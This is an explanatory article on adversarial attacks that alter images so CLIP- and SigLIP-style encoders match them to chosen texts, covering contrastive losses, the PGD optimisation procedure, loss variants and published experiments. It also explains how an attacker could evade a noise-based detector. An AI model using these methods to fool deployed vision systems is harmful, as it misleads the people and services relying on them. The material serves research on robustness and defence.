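# Cross-modal alignment attacks on CLIP-style image-text encoders

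## How does an encoder like CLIP decide that an image matches a text?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. The closeness of the two lists measures how well the text describes the image, and many later models work the same way. In a cross-modal alignment attack, someone alters an image until its numbers are close to those of a text that the image does not depict. For example, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, altered a picture of a Magritte painting of an apple so that its numbers matched those of the sentence "Everything we see hides another thing," while the picture still looked like the painting to a person.

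### Two encoders, one space

In the most downloaded version of CLIP, both the image encoder and the text encoder are transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Each encoder outputs a vector, called the embedding of its input. In the CLIP models that Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained for *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, image and text embeddings each have 512 entries.

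CLIP then divides each embedding by its length, as shown in the pseudocode in OpenAI's original paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). All embeddings now have length 1 and differ only in direction. The match score is the cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Because both have length 1, this equals their dot product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle and −1 means opposite directions.

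The two encoders work separately. The image encoder receives no text, so it produces the same vector for a photograph whether the user searches for cats or fire engines.

A contrastive encoder consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give matching image-text pairs similar embeddings and other pairs dissimilar ones.

### CLIP's contrastive loss

OpenAI collected image-caption pairs from a crawl of websites and from existing datasets, according to its *Model Card*. The pairs record which caption accompanied which image but not how well the caption fits, so training can only contrast right pairings with wrong ones.

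Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every caption, N² cosines in all, of which N belong to true pairs. Write xᵢ for the normalised embedding of image i and yᵢ for that of its caption. The loss, as Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) write it in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, is

$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

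The first fraction compares image i with every caption in the batch, and the second compares caption i with every image. Each fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns a set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss falls as the true pair's share rises towards 1.

The number t is a scale factor, the inverse of what machine-learning papers usually call the temperature. It enlarges the differences between cosines, which would otherwise be too small to matter. With t = 1 and a batch of 32,768 pairs, a true caption with a cosine of 1 would get a share of about 0.02% even if every other caption had a cosine of −1. Training adjusts t along with the encoders' weights, and OpenAI capped it at 100.

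The loss depends only on the differences between cosines. Adding the same amount to every cosine in the batch multiplies the numerator and denominator of each fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose that t = 100, the batch again holds 32,768 pairs, and every wrong caption has a cosine exactly 0.05 below the right one's. The right caption's share is then less than half a percent, because the 32,767 small terms for the wrong captions add up to a large total. With a gap of 0.15, its share is 99%. Both results are the same whether the right caption's cosine is 0.9 or 0.3.

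High scores still matter somewhat in training. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) point out that the loss is lowest when every image embedding coincides with its caption's, which would make every matching cosine equal to 1. But many other arrangements give a loss almost as low. They placed three image points and three text points in a plane and found that the loss was close to zero whenever each point's partner was its nearest neighbour in the other group, even when the two groups were well apart.

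Training moves each embedding in a direction given by the gradient. For a caption, the gradient combines a pull towards its own image with a push away from all images in the batch, with each image's push weighted by its softmax share. Once the matching image has nearly all the softmax share, the pull and push cancel and the caption's embedding stops moving. A contrastive encoder can therefore finish training with only modest cosine similarity between matching pairs. CLIP does keep its image and text embeddings in separate regions, a pattern known as the modality gap.

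### SigLIP's sigmoid loss

The main variant comes from Google DeepMind. SigLIP, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the two encoders and the cosine but treats each image-text combination in the batch as its own yes-or-no question. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{sigmoid}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

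where zᵢⱼ is 1 if image i and text j belong together and −1 if they do not. (This follows the paper's pseudocode; the equation printed in the paper has the sign of b reversed.) The bias b is a second number that training adjusts. It is there because wrong combinations vastly outnumber right ones: a batch of 32,768 pairs contains over a billion combinations, of which 32,768 are true. Zhai and colleagues start training with t = 10 and b = −10, so that an image and a text at right angles begin with a match probability of about 1 in 22,000, not far from the true rate of 1 in 32,768.

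The sigmoid loss takes less memory because it needs no sum over the whole batch. On four of Google's TPU-v4 chips, Zhai and colleagues could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs with it, compared with 2,048 with the softmax loss. The sigmoid loss also gave clearly better models at batch sizes below about 16,000, though the difference shrank as batches grew.

The more important change for interpreting a score is that all pairs now share one threshold. The match probability is one half when the cosine equals −b/t, whatever the other texts are. Training determines where that threshold falls. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2025) proved in *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* that adjusting t and b can bring the loss down to zero for a whole family of embedding arrangements, as long as a margin separates matching from non-matching pairs. As in CLIP, a matching pair therefore doesn't need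 a high cosine.

### Zero-shot classification

These encoders are best known for zero-shot classification, which labels an image with the class whose description has the most similar embedding, without any training on those classes. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder embeds it. Researchers often write several phrasings per class and average their embeddings, as Char and colleagues do. The system then computes the cosine similarity between the image embedding and each class embedding, multiplies each result by the scale and applies a softmax.

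Take an image with cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to three labels, and a scale of 100:

| Label | Cosine | Cosine × 100 | Softmax share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a cat | 0.30 | 30 | 99.3% |
| a photo of a dog | 0.25 | 25 | 0.67% |
| a photo of a fox | 0.20 | 20 | 0.0045% |

The result looks nearly certain, but it comes from a cosine gap of only 0.05. Multiplying that gap by the scale of 100 gives 5, so the second label is e⁵, or about 148, times less likely than the first. Cosines of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.00 would give exactly the same percentages. With a scale of 10, the original cosines would give "cat" only 51%. The percentage therefore depends on how far one label's cosine is from those of the other labels on the list, and on a scale set during training.

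The result also depends on the list of labels. If the photograph shows a rabbit and no label mentions rabbits, the three shares still add up to 100% and one label still gets the largest share. OpenAI's model card warns that CLIP's performance varies with the set of classes, and gives this as a reason to test the model on each specific task.

When one text scores only slightly higher than another, their order is easy to reverse, even without an attacker. Chowers and colleagues show an ordinary test image that CLIP labels differently when the template changes from "a photo of a" to "photograph of the", even though the choice is still between a dog and a frog. They report that changing the template can reduce such models' accuracy by more than 6%.

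### Best match or fixed threshold

Some systems, including certain robots that search for an object by name, accept a text as a match if its cosine with the image is above a fixed threshold, rather than comparing labels with one another to pick the best. In the example above, a threshold of 0.27 would accept only "cat". At 0.22 the system would accept both "cat" and "dog", and at 0.35 it would report that it had found none of the three.

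A threshold on the cosine allows the answer "none of these", which a softmax over a closed list does not. But the decision then depends on the cosine's absolute level, which CLIP's softmax loss constrains only loosely. If all the cosines for an image drop by 0.10, the best label stays the same, but a threshold of 0.27 can reject every label.

SigLIP is better suited to an absolute test because it gives each text its own probability. The sample code in Hugging Face's *SigLIP (shape-optimized model)* applies the sigmoid separately to "a photo of 2 cats" and "a photo of 2 dogs", so the two results need not add up to 1. In a Hugging Face discussion, a member of the PyTorch Image Models project reports that a picture of a beignet scored 0.517 for "A Beignet." and 0.0 for a dog, a cat and a donut, and adds that a score of 0.1 to 0.2 can sometimes be "a pretty good match". A cut-off of 0.5 would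 miss those matches. For classification, however, *BiCLIP* (2026) describes how users typically put SigLIP's scores through a softmax over the classes, which makes the choice relative again.

The attacker's task depends on which of the two rules is used. If the label with the highest cosine is chosen, changing "cat" to "dog" in the example requires shifting the difference between the two cosines by a little over 0.05, and lowering the cosine with "cat" helps as much as raising the one with "dog". If the rule is a threshold of 0.35, the attacker has to raise the cosine with "dog" by 0.10, and lowering the one with "cat" doesn't help.

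### Which encoders are in common use

OpenAI's original CLIP models are still very widely downloaded in 2026. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, shows 23.7 million downloads in a month for ViT-B/32. For the larger ViT-L/14, OpenAI's *Model Card* page shows 6.4 million, while an earlier copy of the listing on Hugging Face showed 28.8 million, so the monthly count varies widely. The same listing shows 2.4 million for FashionCLIP and 831,000 for Microsoft's BiomedCLIP, which are specialised descendants of CLIP.

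These download counts overstate real use. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that automated software inflates the raw figures for models from before 2023 by repeatedly downloading them without using them. When they counted only downloads within a year of each model's creation, ViT-L/14 still accounted for 2.1% of all downloads on the site since 2020, the fourth-highest share of any model.

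The SigLIP family scores higher in tests. In *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), a SigLIP model averaged 77.1 on image-text retrieval (finding the right text for an image, and the reverse), against 70.0 for an OpenAI CLIP model with the same type of image encoder. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that the second generation beats the first at every model size in zero-shot classification and image-text retrieval. Adoption seems to lag behind quality. The page for Google's *SigLIP 2 So400m* shows about 800,000 downloads a month.

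Many people use these encoders without knowing it, because larger systems contain them. Char and colleagues list image generation, video understanding and image segmentation among the applications built on CLIP. According to *Combating Textual Noise and Redundancy* (2026), LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that can answer questions about pictures, uses CLIP's image encoder, and LLaVA-Video uses SigLIP's. Developers may leave the encoder's weights unchanged when they build such a system. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) paired 70 image encoders with three language models and trained every combination this way, adjusting only the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder. If the weights are unchanged, an attacker who downloads the public encoder has an exact copy of the part of the system that processes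 images.

OpenAI's model card describes CLIP as a research output and lists any deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. For images, the alteration is usually a small change to many pixels. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so papers state the budget as a fraction of 255. At ε = 8/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128.

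An untargeted attack aims for any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker has chosen. Zhang and colleagues explain that several earlier attacks on contrastive encoders were untargeted. These attacks raised the contrastive loss to move an image's embedding away from its correct position, but did not control where it ended up. Cross-modal alignment attacks are targeted. The attacker starts with a source image, chooses a target text, and moves the image's embedding towards the text's. The result is a mismatched image, whose embedding lies near that of a text it does not depict.

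Because the attack changes the image's embedding, the attacker does not need to know how the system will use that embedding. The same altered image may cause errors in a classifier, a search engine and an image generator if all three use the same encoder.

Attacks also differ in the access they require:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has the encoder's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how each pixel affects the embedding. For CLIP and SigLIP anyone can get this far, since the weights are public.
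- In a transfer attack, the attacker has no access to the encoder in question, and optimises the image on one or more other encoders in the hope that the result carries over.
- In a query attack, the attacker can submit images to the encoder and read its outputs, as with a commercial service, but cannot look inside. The search then proceeds by trial and error.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a hybrid in which the attacker prepares an image on public encoders and then refines it with queries to the private one.

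The attacks covered here work on a trained, unmodified encoder, and the attacker controls only the image that goes into it. Poisoning is a different kind of attack, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data so that the resulting encoder is faulty.

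## How is an image optimised to match a text it does not show?

The attack works much like the encoder's training, except that the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The attacker calculates how each pixel value affects the image's similarity to the target text, moves every value slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats.

### The basic procedure

Write x for the source image, δ for the change the attacker adds to it, f(x + δ) for the resulting image embedding and y for the embedding of the target text. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

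$$L(\delta) = 1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\qquad\text{with } |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

This is the loss that Zhang and colleagues used for their altered Magritte. It is 1 when the two embeddings are at right angles and 0 when they point the same way. The usual way to minimise it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which goes as follows:

1. Encode the target text once. The text never changes, so from here on y is a fixed list of numbers and the text encoder has no further part to play.
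2. Run the current image through the image encoder and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Clip the total change back into the budget, and clip the pixel values to the range an image can hold.
6. Repeat from step 2, for a set number of rounds or until the cosine is high enough.

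The gradient calculation in step 3 starts in the embedding space. If u is the image embedding divided by its length and c is the current cosine, the cosine rises fastest when the embedding moves along y − cu. This is the part of the text embedding at right angles to the image embedding, so moving along it turns the image embedding towards the text embedding. Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, then carries this direction back through the encoder layer by layer to the pixels, giving one number for each colour value of each pixel.

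Steps 4 and 5 together are

$$\delta^{(k+1)}=\operatorname{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(k)}-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(\delta^{(k)})\big)\Big).$$

Suppose a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is 4/255 and the step is 1/255. If raising the value keeps improving the match to the text, it goes to 121, 122, 123 and 124. The next step would take it to 125, but clipping returns it to 124. If the gradient later changes sign, the value comes back down.

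The update uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the budget applies to each pixel value separately. A value with a weak effect is allowed to change as much as one with a strong effect, and leaving it unchanged would weaken the attack. Some attacks instead use Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each pixel value, and clip the result afterwards.

Resizing and rounding both affect the result. CLIP-style models resize an image before encoding it, commonly to 224×224 pixels, and attacks often optimise the resized version. Ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker who optimises fractions must round them at the end, which can undo part of the gain when each value may change by only a few units. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, avoided this by using whole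 numbers throughout.

### Why tiny changes are enough

For a small enough change, the cosine moves by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient:

$$\Delta\cos\;\approx\;\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

This sum is largest within the budget when every δᵢ has magnitude ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which makes the sum equal to ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) states this result for any differentiable loss.

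A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. At ε = 4/255, each value can change by up to about 0.0157 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a total of about 2,361. Suppose the average absolute gradient is 0.0001 (a round number chosen for illustration). Changing one value by the full budget then moves the cosine by less than two millionths, but changing all of them in the right directions moves it by about 0.24.

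Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If every gradient has the same size and the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of values. That total is about 0.0006, some 390 times smaller than the attack's. Ordinary camera noise can therefore have little effect on an image that is still vulnerable to an optimised change no larger than the noise.

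With the same gradient, even a budget of 1/255 would move the cosine by about 0.06, more than the 0.05 gap between "cat" and "dog" in the earlier classification example. This is consistent with the results in *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), where Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary CLIP model with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell from 63.9% to 0.0%.

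Larger images give the attacker more values to change, but vulnerability grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Goodfellow and co-workers had earlier estimated that it grows in direct proportion, but networks with more inputs usually start with smaller weights, which slows the growth. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for untrained networks of several common types and found in experiments that it persisted after training. By that rule, going from 224×224 to 336×336 pixels, as one version of CLIP does, would make the first-order effect 1.5 times as large. Their proofs do not cover transformers, so for CLIP the rule is only a guide.

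The sum is also only an approximation, because the gradient changes as the image does. This is why attackers take many small steps rather than one large one, and why larger budgets bring diminishing returns. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) ran a 20-step attack on CLIP ViT-B/32 and reached an average cosine of 0.43 with the target text at 4/255, 0.48 at 16/255 and 0.49 at 64/255. Part of that levelling off comes from their settings, because twenty Adam steps of about 0.01 can move a pixel value by only about 0.2, or 51/255, which is less than the largest budget. With 100 steps of PGD, they reached 0.57 at 16/255 and 0.63 at 64/255, so quadrupling the budget still added only 0.06.

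### Variants of the loss

The alignment loss raises one cosine and ignores everything else. Other losses suit other goals:

| Loss | What the attacker minimises | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1 − cosine with the target text | A high score for the target, with no list of labels needed |
| Two-term | Cosine with the true class minus cosine with the target, each weighted | A lower score for the true class as well |
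| Cross-entropy | −log of the target's softmax share | The target wins against a given list of labels |
| Away from the true text | Cosine with the true class | Some wrong label, which the attacker does not choose |
| Label-free | Cosine with the original image's embedding | An embedding far from where it was, with no text needed |

Optimising only for similarity to the target text suits an attack on a system with a fixed similarity threshold, or one where the attacker doesn't know which other texts the system will compare. If the system picks the best label from a list, the attacker could also lower the true label's score, which this objective leaves out.

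The attack by Yang and Zhou moves the image towards the target text and away from the true class. The target's cosine has a weight of 0.4. The true class's cosine has a weight of 0.5 while the encoder still classifies the image correctly, and 0.1 once it no longer does. The attack therefore gives more weight at first to moving away from the true class, and then mostly to approaching the target.

Cross-entropy extends this to every label on the list. With c for the cosines, T for the target and s for the encoder's scale factor, it is

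$$-\log p_T=-s\,c_T+\log\sum_j e^{s\,c_j}.$$

As in CLIP's training, the gradient pulls the image embedding toward the target text and pushes it away from the other texts, mostly the highest-scoring ones. The gradient shrinks as the target's softmax probability approaches 100%. An attack that scales its steps by the gradient's size then slows to a halt, while one that uses only the gradient's sign keeps taking steps of the same size.

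A cross-entropy attack can thus give the target label a probability near 1 even when the image's cosine similarity to that label is modest. With a logit scale of 100 and ten labels, the target's probability reaches 90% once its cosine similarity exceeds each of the other nine by 0.044.

Researchers who test defences also use the difference of logits ratio. This loss divides the gap between the true class and the target by another gap between high-ranking labels. Multiplying all cosines by the same factor, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the ratio unchanged. A large scale factor in the encoder therefore doesn't weaken the attack.

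The last two losses in the table are untargeted. The loss that moves the image away from its true text requires knowing what the picture shows, but the label-free loss needs only the picture. With the label-free loss, the perturbed image starts out identical to the original, so the cosine between their embeddings is at its maximum of 1 and the gradient is zero. The attacker therefore has to add a little random noise before the first step.

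Wang and colleagues compared targeted and untargeted losses on ImageNet at 4/255 with 50 steps. Three losses each reduced ordinary CLIP's accuracy from 63.9% to 0.0%: moving away from the true text, targeted cross-entropy, and the targeted ratio. The label-free loss reduced it to 0.1%. (*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) uses the same budget and number of steps for a similar set of attacks.) An accuracy of 0.0% means that the encoder always gave a wrong label, but accuracy does not measure how often a targeted attack produced the label the attacker wanted.

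### Starting from a photograph or from noise

When the attacker starts from a photograph, the perturbation budget keeps the picture recognisable. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong et al., 2021) showed this with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step version of PGD. The result looked almost identical to the original but had a much higher CLIP score for the query text.

An attacker who starts from noise has no picture to preserve, so they can drop the perturbation budget and only have to keep pixel values within their valid range. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started with random pixel values and raised the image's cosine similarity with a text such as "a photo of a bedroom" to 0.6. They give figures of about 0.3 for natural photographs with simple prompts of this kind and about 0.25 for unoptimised noise. The extra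 freedom led to a higher score when Freiberger and colleagues optimised single images for ten artwork titles at once. The image that began as noise scored about 0.54, the one that began as an existing picture scored 0.45 to 0.49, and the real artworks scored 0.27 to 0.33.

With an ordinary encoder, an image that starts as noise and can change without limit mostly doesn't turn into a picture of the text it is optimised to match. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes this optimisation from a noisy grey image. Ordinary CLIP models gave mainly noise, while models with adversarial fine-tuning (further training on attacked images) gave clearly recognisable features of the text. The loss depends only on the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings, and a diffuse pattern across thousands of pixels is an easier way to raise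 it than a depiction of the text.

People who wanted real pictures from CLIP had to restrict the search. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022) used a similar text-matching loss but adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of the pixels, so every candidate was something the generator could draw, and the images gradually came to match the text. Using a generator does not always work. Liu and colleagues started from a generated image of a dog and optimised for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the image still showed a dog, with slightly different colours.

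In this experiment, averaging the score over many randomly shifted, resized, recoloured and partly masked copies of the image solved the problem. A pattern that depends on exact pixel positions fails on most of the copies, but a cat is still recognisable in them. Optimising the averaged score soon turned the dog into a white cat. The ordinary score rose by a similar amount with or without averaging, so it did not distinguish the cat from the altered dog.

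*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) gets a similar effect without a generator. Optimising an image at full resolution for "a beautiful photo of the University of Cambridge, detailed" produced what looked like pure noise. Optimising at many resolutions at once, with added noise and small random shifts, produced a much more natural-looking image. In both cases, the loss was the cosine similarity with the text.

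An attack can also start from a blank canvas. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) limits how much of the canvas may change rather than how much each pixel may change. It counts an attack as successful if the chosen target ranks among the top few in a large bank of candidates.

### Fort's experiments on CLIP in 2021

An attack of this kind appeared within about a week of CLIP's release, in Stanislav Fort's January 2021 blog post *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*. Fort used CLIP to classify the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and frog. CLIP's zero-shot labels were right for 87.37% of them.

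Fort then chose a wrong class for an image and minimised the cross-entropy loss for it by gradient descent on the pixels. Fewer than 100 steps were typically enough to give the wrong class a probability above 90%, and the altered image still looked much like the original. The post shows examples but gives no success rate over the whole test set and no fixed budget. Wang and colleagues later measured accuracy under untargeted attacks with a fixed budget. The CLIP model they tested got 88.1% of CIFAR-10 right before an attack and 0.5% after ten steps at 1/255.

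In the more original part of the post, Fort optimised an image for one word and then tested it with related words. An airplane image altered to read as "frog" also read as "toad" when he replaced every label with a near-synonym. When he used long descriptions instead, an airplane image altered to read as "deer" came out as "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", while the original came out as "vehicle that flies in the air". Fort reports that the effect was much weaker for such vague descriptions.

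He concluded that the altered image really does look like the new class to the model, rather than exploiting a quirk of one label. The examples do show that the error is not tied to a single word, but the text encoder alone would explain much of this. If "frog" and "toad" have similar embeddings, an image whose embedding moves towards one will usually move towards the other, whatever pixel pattern caused the movement.

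Later work shows that the error does not always carry over to other wordings. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, attacked images from six ImageNet animal classes by lowering their similarity with "A photo of a" followed by the class name. Every attack lowered that score, but when they scored the same images against richer descriptions from a language model, such as one comparing a platypus to a beaver with a duck's bill, only 64.8% of the scores fell. With a method that compares parts of the image with those descriptions, only 28.6% fell. Some attacked images matched the richer descriptions better than the originals had.

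These results qualify Fort's finding but don't contradict it, because his attacks moved images towards a chosen text, while these moved them away from one. An image that ends up very close to "frog" can't be far from "toad", but an image that has moved away from one phrase about a platypus could be almost anywhere, including near another phrase about a platypus. The 28.6% also reflects both the change of wording and a change in how the method treats the image, since it scores separate parts. The paper's remedy for an attack that must survive rewording is to optimise against the average of many descriptions instead of a single template.

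Fort returned to the subject in March 2021, after OpenAI had shown that a handwritten label stuck on an object can change CLIP's answer. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort pasted the correct class name onto all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which raised accuracy to 100%. Even with the correct name on the image, small pixel changes still made CLIP choose other classes.

Fort also limited where the changes could go. In one example, the wrong class scored 98% when the attack could change the whole image and 96% when it had to leave the label untouched. When he allowed changes only inside the label, the same perturbation budget often failed to change the answer. He suggests the label's small area as a possible reason. This fits the sum above, since changing fewer pixel values leaves fewer small effects to add up.

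### "Unaligning Everything"

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) targeted the embedding itself, rather than a label on a list as Fort did, and claimed in *Unaligning Everything* that any image can match any text. They worked mainly with ImageBind, a Meta model that places images, texts and sounds in one embedding space. Its image and text encoders come from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP.

Their loss is half the squared distance between the two embeddings:

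$$L=\tfrac12\,\lVert f(x+\delta)-y\rVert^2 .$$

If both embeddings have length 1, this loss equals 1 − cos, so it is the alignment loss in another form. If the lengths differ, minimising the loss also pushes them together, which does not affect the cosine. The bigger difference from PGD is that the method has no perturbation budget. It starts at the original image and takes small gradient steps until the loss settles, which took about 8,000 steps at the fastest rate described and 40,000 at the slowest. The change stays small because the search finds a match close to the original image.

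They used 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) as target texts, along with longer comments from a public dataset. The images came from ImageNet and MS-COCO, two standard photo collections. They counted an alignment as successful if ImageBind, used as a zero-shot classifier, then chose the target text. The success rate for the short comments was 100%. In one example, they matched the same strawberry picture to each of the 68 one-token comments, and every version got a probability close to 1 for its own comment. In another, pictures of a stop sign, a road intersection, a bridge, a building and a tunnel were all classified as the sign "speed limit 70".

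The criterion is a fair but lenient test of whether the optimisation worked. The classifier is the same model that supplied the gradients, and the target text only has to score higher than the other texts on the list. The criterion does not test whether the image would show any similarity to the target under a different model.

Salman and colleagues also compared the cosines between different toxic comments with the cosines between each altered image and its target. The two ranges did not overlap, so the images were closer to their targets than the comments were to one another. They take this as the reason that an image can be matched to any selected text, but strictly, it doesn't guarantee a match. If two texts are 60° apart and an image is 40° from its target, the image could be only 20° from the other text and would be matched to that text instead. The target is certain to be the closest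 text only if its angle to the image is less than half its angle to the nearest other text. The classification results are therefore better evidence that the matching works.

Peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how much an image has changed, averaged between 43 and 47 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of one or two units out of 255. The structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical, averaged 0.980 to 0.985. But without a budget, a few pixels can change by much more. The largest change in an image averaged 0.09 for one-token comments and 0.03 for three-token comments, or about 23/255 and 8/255 if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Such large changes were rare. The paper reports about 4,500 pixels that changed by more than 0.03 and 25 that changed by more than 0.1. The claim that nobody would notice is based on these measures and the printed examples, not on tests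 with viewers.

Adding random noise changed the labels of the altered images far more easily than those of the originals, and Salman and colleagues propose using this difference to detect altered images. An attacker who expects the test could average the loss over noisy copies during the optimisation, as Liu and colleagues did with altered copies for their cat example.

The central result has held up for ordinary encoders, but it was less new than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues had already aligned images with arbitrary texts in ImageBind in 2023, within standard perturbation limits. The attack can also work in 20 steps rather than thousands. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, Yang and Zhou's 20-step attack raised the average cosine similarity to 0.43, well above the roughly 0.3 typical of natural photographs paired with a simple matching text.

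The word "everything" needs more qualification. Against two versions of CLIP with adversarial fine-tuning, the same 20-step attack at 4/255 reached average cosine similarities of only 0.24 and 0.19. On ordinary CLIP, even 100 steps at 64/255 gave 0.63, which is an angle of about 51° between the image and text embeddings. At least in attacks of that length, the image embedding gets closer to the target text embedding than a real photograph's would, but does not reach it.

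## Why can almost any picture be moved to match almost any text?

Small pixel changes add up to a large effect only because the trained encoder responds to them, and researchers disagree about why it does. One explanation concerns how many images match a text. Another concerns the modality gap, which means that image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space. An older explanation, from work on ordinary image classifiers, is that networks learn faint patterns that predict the right answer but people don't notice.

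### How much of image space matches a text

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that CLIP ViT-B/32 scores at 0.6 or more for a given text. They sampled this set by optimising many images from random noise. They then measured how many directions the samples varied in, and did the same for real photographs of scenes such as bedrooms.

Their main measure is the participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along the D principal directions of variation, it is

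$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_{j}\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_{j}\lambda_j^2}.$$

The estimated dimension is 3 when variance is equal in three directions, but only 1.4 when the variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, because most of the variation then lies in one direction. The maximum for a 224×224 colour image is 150,528, the number of pixel values. The estimate was above 135,000 for CLIP's matching sets and about 20 for the photographs. A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, gave at least 3,450 for CLIP and about 45 for the photographs.

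The meaning of the text made no difference. The nonsense prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" gave a set of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples for both looked like noise. Image size also mattered little. For 32×32-pixel images, which have 3,072 values, the participation ratio was 2,650 for the prompt "a photo of a cat" but 10 for real cat pictures.

Part of the reason is that the encoder turns 150,528 pixel values into an embedding of only 512 numbers. Whatever the encoder has learned, the pixels of any image can therefore be changed slightly in at least 150,016 independent directions while the embedding stays the same to a first approximation. This leaves room for a huge variety of images with nearly the same embedding, whether the text is a real phrase or gibberish.

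The comparison with photographs is also less direct than it looks. The figure of 20 describes a sample of actual photographs. The full set of images that a person would accept as a bedroom is broader, because it includes bedrooms with faint noise in every pixel. CLIP's samples started as uniform noise, which varies equally in all directions and so already has almost the maximum participation ratio. The result does show that the samples could reach 0.6 without becoming like one another.

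A score of 0.6 is about twice what a matching photograph normally gets. An image can be moved that far partly because the training loss compares ordinary images with captions and does not directly limit which other images can score that high.

### From dimension to distance

A large set of matching images helps an attacker only if some of them lie close to the source image. Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to distance with a toy model, in which the matching set is an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of d dimensions at a random position in the D-dimensional space of images. The expected squared distance from a random image x to the ellipsoid 𝓔 is roughly

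$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}(x,\mathcal{E})^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2,$$

where R_eff is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each pixel value of the random image differs from the ellipsoid's centre by an amount whose expected square is 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, nothing reduces that difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions the ellipsoid extends some way towards the image, and the second term is the distance that remains.

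For images with 3,072 values, the estimated squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The squared distance between two random images is 512.

The distance in this formula depends on the set's width as well as its dimension. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii close to zero would still be at a squared distance of about 512. The radii in the model are chosen to match the estimated volume of an undefended network's set. Even a squared distance of 50 is well beyond a typical attack, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a squared length of about 3. The toy model shows how dimension could matter, but not that it brings a match within the attacker's budget.

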